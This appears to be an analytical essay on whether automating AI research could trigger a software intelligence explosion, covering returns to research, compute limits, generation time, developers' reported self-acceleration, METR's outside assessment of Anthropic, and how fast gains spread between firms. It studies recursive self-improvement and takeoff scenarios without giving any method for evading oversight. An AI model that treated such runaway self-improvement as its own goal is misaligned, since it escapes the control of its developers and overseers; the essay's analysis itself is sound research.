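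Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) explains the threshold with an imaginary AI researcher that writes one paper a month. Two papers are enough to double the software's efficiency, so the same chips can then run two AI researchers. If the next doubling takes 6 papers and the one after that takes 18, the growing team completes them in 3 months and then 4.5. If they take only 3 and 4.5 papers, the team completes them in 1.5 months and then about 1.1. If that pattern continued, infinitely many doublings would fit into eight months. The threshold is r = 1, where each doubling takes twice as many papers as the last.

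Each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. If the first takes a month and r is 0.7, the next four take about 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Progress slows, but software still becomes about 30 times as efficient in under a year. If r is 3, the next four take about 19, 12, 8 and 5 days, and the whole series would end in less than three months if no physical limit stopped it.

The best evidence on r comes from Epoch's studies of past software. The central estimates are 1.4 for computer vision (with a range of 0.8 to 2.4), 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming (a method of finding the best plan under constraints) and 1.6 for how efficiently reinforcement learning uses data. Forethought adjusts these upwards for improvements made after the main training run and for new abilities, each of which might double r. Its best guess is between about 1 and 4. It reduces this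 to between about 0.5 and 2 if the supply of chips stops growing, because all the past progress happened while compute was increasing.

These adjustments are informed guesses, and any one of them could move r across the threshold, so the estimate is reason to think an explosion is plausible, but not that it is likely.

Whitfill and Wu show that the threshold for r depends on the elasticity, σ. If σ is above 1, an r above 1 is enough for an explosion. If σ is 1, r has to exceed 1 divided by the weight of thinking, so the threshold is 2 with equal weights and 3 if thinking has a third of the weight. If σ is below 1, an explosion requires ideas to become easier to find as software improves, which they consider implausible. The range to compare with these stricter thresholds is Forethought's 1 to 4, because the lower range already allows for fixed hardware.

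### Whether experiments would become cheaper

Forethought has several replies to the worry that limited compute for experiments would hold back AI research. More efficient software would let each experiment use less compute, so the same chips could run more of them. AI researchers could catch bugs before an experiment started and stop it as soon as the answer was clear. They could also learn about large models from small ones, as OpenAI did when it predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the compute.

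The second specification shows when the first of these replies fails. Suppose better software makes every chip ten times as effective. The developer can run ten times as many experiments of the old size, but its next full model is also ten times as powerful. If experiments have to grow in proportion to that model to be useful, the developer can run no more of them than before.

Small experiments give only a one-time gain unless the method improves. If a test at a thousandth of full scale is always good enough, the developer can run a thousand times as many experiments from the start, but that multiple never grows. To escape the limit, AI researchers would have to learn from experiments that keep shrinking relative to the final model. Anthropic had trouble transferring its agents' method to large models, which is a reason to doubt that this would be easy.

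### The burden of proof

The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024) that believers in an intelligence explosion have not justified their assumptions about growth. He says their view requires growth to keep accelerating until machines are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people, rather than just be rapid for a period. He considers this an extraordinary claim that requires extraordinary evidence. World population once seemed to be accelerating too, and a well-known model published in 1960 predicted that it would become infinite by 2026.

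Thorstad also argues that good ideas become harder to find in almost every field. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of research (adjusted for inflation) produced more than 40 approved drugs in the United States, but by the 2000s the same amount produced less than one. His main example from computing is Moore's law, the doubling of chip capacity about every two years. Maintaining that pace from 1971 to 2014 took a large increase in research, because research productivity fell 18-fold.

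But the chip example is weaker than it sounds. Capacity doubled about 21 times over the period. If the drop in productivity meant that research effort had to rise 18-fold, effort doubled only about four times, which gives an r of about 5. Ideas became much harder to find, but r stayed far above 1. Forethought similarly estimates an r of about 7 for hardware in general and 5 for AI chips, though it warns that these may be too high. Growth under Moore's law didn't explode because faster chips couldn't replace the people and factories that produced the next ones.

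Thorstad's point about how long the growth has to last is harder to answer. Forethought accepts that r must eventually fall to zero as software approaches physical limits. It expects those limits to be far above the level of the first AI that can automate research, partly because humans are probably only the first species on Earth clever enough to do science. This argument is reasonable, but it doesn't measure how quickly r would fall.

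### How strong the loop is today

Cunningham and colleagues tried to work out whether AI progress already sustains its own acceleration. Their main feedback loop runs from better algorithms to more capable AI and back to better algorithms. It is strong enough if the product of three numbers is above 1:

- the returns to research effort, which they put at about 1, because software efficiency and research effort both roughly triple each year
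- the increase in capability from better algorithms, which they put at 6.5 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many AI tests
- the increase in research effort from greater capability, for which they have almost no direct evidence

The third number would therefore have to be at least 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means each extra point on the index would have to raise research effort by at least 15% or so. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

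To estimate the true figure roughly, Cunningham and colleagues used a survey in which Anthropic's staff said that Claude made them about four times as productive. The index had risen 16 points since early 2025, when the benefit was close to zero, so each point raised productivity by about 9%. On this estimate, the loop was a little over half as strong as it needed to be. They think that the fourfold figure is too high and that the benefit per point is increasing.

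This conclusion depends heavily on its inputs. METR's survey of technical workers found productivity gains of 1.4 to 2 times. With those figures, the loop would have to become roughly 3.5 to 7 times stronger, which is close to Naam's estimate of 5 to 10. But Cunningham and colleagues cite one recent estimate that software efficiency improves tenfold a year instead of threefold. If only that figure changes, the threshold falls to about 7% per point, and the loop would already be strong enough.

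The calculation leaves out a second kind of loop, in which firms spend revenue from AI on more chips. This could relieve a shortage of compute for experiments, but it would be slower because firms have to sell services and build data centres first.

The gains from a strong loop can also run out. Suppose half the cost of training comes from a process AI can improve and half from one it can't. Even if AI made the first process free, the total cost would only halve. Cunningham and colleagues call a temporary acceleration of this kind a "growth spurt".

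A lack of training compute could have a similar effect. Research by Gundlach and others found that pretraining algorithms had improved by a factor of about 2.5 a year at the largest scales but only 1.5 a year at small ones. If many improvements work only in larger models, progress could stall once models stopped growing, however many ideas researchers had. But developers may have found these improvements because they were building larger models, and might have found different ones otherwise.

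### The time each round takes

These calculations mostly treat progress as continuous, but developers improve AI in rounds. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord calls the length of a round the generation time and argues that it largely determines the shape of the curve.

If the first round of improvement takes a year and each later round takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many rounds fit into two years. If the rounds take a year, half a year, a third of a year and so on, they also get shorter, but their total length grows without limit. Capability then can't become infinite by any fixed date, even if each round brings a far larger gain than the last.

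In practice, Ord expects generation time to reach a minimum. If each round takes at least a month, there can be at most 12 a year. An AI that doubled its ability every round could still become 4,096 times as capable in a year, but its growth would be no faster than exponential. Ord thinks progress could plausibly speed up while AI shortens the rounds, then continue at a fast but steady exponential rate, and finally level off.

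Forethought replies that AI could keep shortening its own training. If training became 30 times as efficient, a developer could finish in a third of the time and still use ten times as much effective compute. Ord agrees that rounds could become much shorter, but doubts that they could keep getting shorter indefinitely. Some loops, such as an agent rewriting its own harness, are very fast, but they cover only a small part of what makes AI better at research and would probably run out of improvements soon.

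Ord's argument gives good reason to doubt the most extreme growth curves, but only weakly suggests that the pace will be manageable. If automation made research ten times as fast and never accelerated it further, each year would still bring as much progress as a decade did at the previous rate.

Without strong assumptions about the shape of the curve, nobody can confirm or rule out an explosion from estimates of r over a limited period, because returns could rise or fall later.

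Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, combines the strength of the loop with its delay. He defines a reproduction number, R, which has to be above 1 for improvements to build on each other, like Yudkowsky's k:

R = (share of the gain that gets through × potential gain in research productivity) / rate at which research gets harder

The share of the potential gain that gets through depends on testing, review and training. A shortage of experimental compute would lower this share, because good ideas would have to wait. If the potential gain is 3 and the rate of hardening is 2, then R is 0.75 when half the gain gets through and 1.35 when 90% does.

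An improvement can multiply by at most R in each cycle, however much research a developer does. If R is 1.5 and a cycle takes six months, it can multiply by at most 2.25 in a year. More compute can speed up progress without changing R, so rapid progress alone doesn't show that a loop is sustaining itself.

Burtsev also shows that laboratories can pass the threshold together when none does so alone. If two laboratories each have an R of 0.7 from their own work and each gain 0.4 from the other's improvements, the pair has an R of 1.1. A self-sustaining loop could therefore appear in an industry before any single system is capable of one.

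Nobody has measured the numbers in Burtsev's formula. In his illustrative scenarios, raising the potential gain from 0.5 to 15 shortens the takeoff from about 53 years to about five months. With a range this wide, the model can predict little until someone measures that gain.

### Experiments that could settle it

The most direct test would be to give equally skilled teams randomly chosen amounts of compute and compare their progress. If compute and labor have equal weight in producing research, a team with a hundredth of the usual compute would keep about 2% of its output if the elasticity of substitution between them were 0.5, 10% if it were 1, and 22% if it were 1.5. These results are far enough apart that even a fairly noisy experiment might distinguish them.

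Cunningham and colleagues suggest that laboratories could vary both staff and compute, though this would be expensive. Using AI agents in place of human researchers would cost less. It would be cheaper still to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

The survey would probably not measure the elasticity well. By the same formula, doubling the researchers alone multiplies effort by 1.33 at an elasticity of 0.5, 1.41 at 1, and 1.44 at 1.5. Few managers could judge their progress precisely enough to tell these apart. A tenfold increase would multiply effort by 1.8, 3.2 and 3.9, which are much easier to distinguish, but managers have less experience of changes that large.

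Whitfill and Wu said in 2025 that they planned randomised trials, but in September 2026 Cunningham and colleagues still listed such experiments as future work. The closest existing result comes from Jaffe and Sherburn, who found that Claude Opus 5.5 saved computing time by choosing experiments well. But one comparison isn't enough to estimate an elasticity or to show how much further the saving could go.

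Small experiments also can't show which of Whitfill and Wu's specifications is right, because the specifications differ on whether useful experiments have to grow along with the leading models. A developer could find out by taking the best ideas from teams with little compute and from teams with a lot, and trying both sets in full-scale training runs, but only a few firms could afford to do that.

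## Whether gains stay with one developer or spread

Few firms can afford full-scale training runs, and several of these firms now say their own AI is speeding up their research. One developer could pull ahead of the rest if the benefits stay inside each firm, but the whole industry speeds up if rivals get the same benefits within a few months.

### What the developers report

The most detailed figures come from Anthropic. The share of its AI research that Claude leads rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. According to the Associated Press, "leads" means Claude can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while people still supervise it. Anthropic used its own models to rate the tasks, so the figure would be inflated if those models overrate their own work.

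If the tasks are a fair measure of researchers' time, Claude's leading 26% of the work would make research at most about 1.35 times as fast. Even if Claude finished its share instantly, the other 74% would take as long as before, so the speed-up would be 1/0.74. A larger speed-up would have to come from Claude's help with tasks that people still lead.

OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had built an automated "research intern". The system can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI wrote this definition and judged for itself that the system met it. In the personal blog post *2027*, therandomarchivist writes that by August OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 workdays of agent running time for every human workday. That figure measures only running time, so an agent that spends all night on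 a dead end adds as much as one that finds something useful.

Google's statements contain no comparable number. therandomarchivist quotes Google's co-founder Sergey Brin, who said on 14 October that the company was "starting to get onto that RSI treadmill" (RSI is recursive self-improvement), meaning that its researchers and models were working together on the next models. Two weeks later, on an earnings call, where executives have reason to sound confident, chief executive Sundar Pichai said that AI was already speeding up Google's training and releases, and that he expected further acceleration over the next year.

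OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, is a safety report on two new models, Astra and Sol. thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes the card's main finding on AI self-improvement, that Astra meets OpenAI's "High" threshold and Sol does not. Astra is the first model with this rating that OpenAI has released publicly. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) explains the category as the ability to contribute to improving AI systems, which is much less than building a successor alone.

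According to therandomarchivist, Astra rewrote the training process for a small language model in one of OpenAI's tests and cut training time by an average of 42.87%, compared with 14.59% for Sol. Training was therefore about 1.75 times as fast with Astra's changes and 1.17 times as fast with Sol's. The experiments were short, and improvements to small models often fail to carry over to large ones.

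The developers' figures measure different things, so nobody can use them to rank the companies. But three rivals made claims of this kind within about two months of each other, which is some evidence that the feedback loop is not limited to one developer.

### An outside check on one developer

All of these claims are self-reported. The closest thing to an independent check is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), a small team spent 11 weeks on it. They reviewed test scores for unreleased models, training compute and staffing data, and interviewed about 15 employees.

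The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* reports that Anthropic's scores on a combined index of tests have risen at 1.9 times the earlier rate since October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause this, which answers one of the sceptics' objections. It tentatively estimates that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration.

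The confidence interval understates the uncertainty. Lorica notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the team analysed the tests, and falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other developers' models. The 1.4 estimate bears most directly on whether gains spread, but it is hard to interpret. Other developers may have sped up less and Anthropic's gains stayed at Anthropic, or some of Anthropic's rapid progress may have been catching up with models that rivals already had.

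Staff who used Anthropic's most capable internal model said they were, on average, about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, double the figure staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. Yet the company's models were improving only about twice as fast, which is odd if the staff were right. They may have exaggerated, as people do in informal polls, or their work may have been held up waiting for experiments. If thinking increases 12-fold, compute stays the same and the two have equal weights, the formula for research effort gives a speed-up of about 1.8 with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, and 3.5 with an elasticity of 1. The first number is close to METR's estimate, but this could easily be a coincidence, since Anthropic's compute was growing too.

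Measures of output have similar problems. Anthropic reported that each engineer was producing eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in earlier years, but said this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculated that eight times the code would still imply that researchers were more than twice as productive overall. That holds only if the new code is as good and as concise as the old, and some of his colleagues disagree with his conclusion.

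### A developer and its agents

*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, quotes METR's finding about one company, Anthropic: AI speeds up its research mainly by assisting people and, to a smaller extent, by working on its own. In a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish summarised METR's view as being that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training alone.

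According to therandomarchivist, about 30,000 research and engineering agents were active at the same time on Anthropic's main internal platform in August. Whether they amount to a single system depends on how much they share. If each agent reports only to the employee who started it, two agents on different teams could repeat the same failed experiment, as two firms might. The number of agents doesn't show how often this happens.

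The evidence supports the view that a developer can use its own AI to speed up its work. The evidence is much weaker for the older idea of a single AI improving itself without its makers' help, because people still provide the direction and much of the judgement.

### How quickly rivals catch up

According to Epoch AI, the developer with the leading model changed 17 times between February 2024 and June 2026, or about once every seven weeks. No developer built a lasting lead with its released models during that period.

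It is less clear that the developers were learning from each other. Suppose two firms improve at the same rate, and each releases a model every four months, two months after the other. Each new model is better than the last one from either firm, so the lead changes hands every two months, or 14 times in 28 months, even if neither firm copies anything. Frequent changes of lead show that rivals are close together, which could be because they share ideas or just because they have similar amounts of talent and compute.

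Open models, whose weights anyone can download, are better evidence of spread. Epoch AI estimates that they trailed the leading models by about four months in 2026. Once an open model catches up, other firms can study and build on it, even if the first developer to reach that level published nothing. Four months is therefore a rough estimate of how long a new level of ability stays exclusive. It may be too low, because followers can target the tests they know they have to do well on.

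A follower can catch up by having the same idea independently, by hiring people who know how the leader did it, or by training on the leading model's answers, which is called distillation. OpenAI says it strengthened its protections against unauthorised distillation for GPT-6.2, so it presumably thinks rivals can learn something valuable this way.

More seriously, both counts cover only released models. The models behind Anthropic's acceleration were still internal when METR published its assessment on 5 November. One of them had finished training in July, so Anthropic had been able to use it for at least three months before anyone outside could buy access. For comparison, open models lag by four months. A developer's actual lead could therefore be several months longer than the lead measured from released models.

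Anthropic is also trying to keep its methods from spreading. It removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative from the public version of the assessment, telling METR that it wanted to take out information that "could accelerate other AI developers". McCandlish said that explaining the speed-up would risk giving others a roadmap. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR also concluded that Anthropic's public risk report in August had understated how much its progress was accelerating. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) said that Anthropic's mid-July models had plausibly crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

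Rivals who relied on that public report would have underestimated Anthropic's pace for about three months. But they could still see its products, and knowing that something is possible often helps people work out how to do it.

### Large ideas and small ones

Hanson expected the best competitor's lead to be narrow if quality depends on many small choices, and wide if it depends on a few crucial ones. Both kinds of improvement have mattered in AI. The transformer was a single design that improved systems for language, speech and images. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said GPT-4 was better than GPT-3 because of a hundred little things.

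Large ideas are easy to copy unless the inventor keeps them secret. Researchers at Google published the transformer design in 2017, and every major developer now uses it, so it did not give its inventors a lasting lead.

A large number of small improvements may protect a lead better than Hanson expected. Suppose that a developer finds 100 changes which each make training 2% more efficient. Together they make it about 7.2 times as efficient. A rival that discovers or copies half of them gets a factor of only 2.7, so the leader is still 2.7 times as efficient as the rival. An employee who moves to the rival might bring five of the missing changes, which would be worth about 10%. By contrast, a single idea worth a factor of 7.2 could cross over in one conversation. (These numbers are illustrative.)

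Hanson could answer that the rival would find 50 changes that the leader had missed. This seems plausible if there are many small improvements to find. The two developers would then be level, and each could gain a great deal by trading with the other.

Even ideas that everyone knows may help some developers more than others. If pretraining algorithms kept improving for three years at the rates that Gundlach and others found, the gain would be about 16-fold for a developer with enormous training runs and 3.4-fold for one with small runs, even if both had read the same papers. Most of the benefit of shared knowledge can therefore stay with the few firms that have enough chips to use it.

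### How the predictions of 2008 turned out

People can now compare several claims from Hanson and Yudkowsky's debate with what has happened since. Few were precise, so any judgment of their accuracy depends partly on interpretation.

| Subject | Yudkowsky | Hanson | Situation in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyc, the database of hand-written knowledge | Had almost no chance of working well | Was a promising approach | Yudkowsky was right, since leading systems learn from data |
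| AI designs | Would stay too different for AIs to trade improvements | Would become more alike as the field matured | Hanson was right, since most leading models are transformers |
| Learned knowledge | Would be hard to pass between AIs, even with the same design | Would become easier to share | Mixed |
| Computing power | Mattered much less than better algorithms | Deserved more weight | Hanson was closer |
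| Who would lead | Possibly one small project | The wider economy of AI developers | A few very large firms |

Cyc's result supports Yudkowsky's view beyond that one project. General systems that learn many skills from data fit his picture better than they fit Hanson's picture of thousands of separate modules. But Yudkowsky also dismissed large, simple neural networks, which turned out to be the general method that worked.

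Hanson was most accurate about whether improvements would spread between systems. In 2008, AI researchers used many incompatible designs, and Yudkowsky thought this would keep one system's improvements from helping another. Hanson compared the field to young technologies such as the car, which begin with many designs and then settle on a standard one. AI has roughly followed this pattern by settling on the transformer, and an improvement to it can now help nearly every developer.

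Whether AIs can share learned knowledge is more disputed. Yudkowsky imagined two AIs that each see an apple for the first time and form their own concept of it. Even if they had the same design, he argued, their thoughts would effectively be in different languages. Researchers have since merged neural networks by averaging their weights, and have connected language models to systems that process images. But averaging usually requires models that share a starting point and early training. If two firms' models have learned different facts, nobody can simply combine their weights to get a model that knows both. Developers mostly run training again for each new model and pass knowledge on through data. This is slower than the instant sharing a single system might have, but much less of a barrier than Yudkowsky expected.

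Yudkowsky's defenders can reasonably reply that researchers in 2008 would perhaps have gained more from the transformer paper than from a shipment of modern chips, since they didn't yet know how to use so much hardware. They can also point out that a laptop can run a fairly good trained model. However, training a leading model takes far more compute than running it, and the models that fit on a laptop are much weaker than the best ones. A project in a basement could not have built today's leading systems, even with the transformer paper.

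Neither Hanson nor Yudkowsky described today's industry very well. A handful of firms lead, fewer than Hanson's picture suggests, and each is far larger than the small project in Yudkowsky's. Hanson also thought emulations of human brains were slightly more likely than human-designed AI to arrive first. This looks wrong, though both men were very unsure about dates.

Overall, the evidence favours Hanson on how improvements spread and Yudkowsky on how general a single system could be. It is less decisive about a local takeoff, because Yudkowsky expected a sudden jump only after AI became good at AI research. Developers were also much more open for most of the period up to 2026, so the record may be a poor guide to how fast later gains will spread if Anthropic's secrecy becomes normal.

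### A constant lag at a faster pace

A short lag can still mean a large gap in ability. Suppose a rival is four months behind the leader and both improve at the same steady pace. The leader then begins to improve five times as fast. If the rival stays four months behind on the calendar, the gap will eventually equal 4 × 5 = 20 months of progress at the old pace.

In the four months before the rival speeds up too, the leader makes as much progress as it would have made in 20 months at the old pace. The rival makes four months' worth, so the gap grows from four months to 20. After that, both move at the new pace and the gap stays the same. At METR's estimate of 1.9 times the earlier pace, a four-month lag would equal only about 7.6 months of progress at the old pace.

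The rival may not speed up exactly four months later. The table shows the situation one year after the leader's pace rises fivefold.

| When the rival speeds up | Gap in months of old progress | Lag on the calendar |
|---|---|---|
| At the same time as the leader | 4 | 0.8 months |
| Four months after the leader | 20 | 4 months |
| Not within the year | 52 | 10.4 months |

A rival could speed up too if the leader sold the AI that was speeding up its own research. OpenAI does this to some extent. Anyone can pay to use GPT-6.2 Astra, the model it rates High for self-improvement, at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. A competitor's engineers could start using it on the day of its release, although OpenAI would have been using it internally for longer. Published methods, staff who change jobs and successful distillation would also narrow the gap between the leader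 and its rivals. The gap would also shrink if the leader ran out of easy improvements first, because rivals could still progress quickly by using methods that others had already found.

The last row is more likely if the leader keeps its best models for its own research, as Anthropic has done for months at a time. A chip shortage could have the same effect, since a rival that knew all the leader's methods might still be unable to run enough agents or experiments. The leader might also use its extra revenue to buy chips that the rival needs. Even a temporary advantage would matter, because in the example the gap grows by four months of progress at the old pace for each month that the rival fails to speed up.

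A leader can also narrow the gap on purpose. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic would slow down or pause only if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same, because a halt by one company would only change who leads. If a rival were four months behind, a leader that stopped all work for six weeks would still be about 11 weeks ahead when it resumed, and the rival would catch up only if the pause lasted the full four months.
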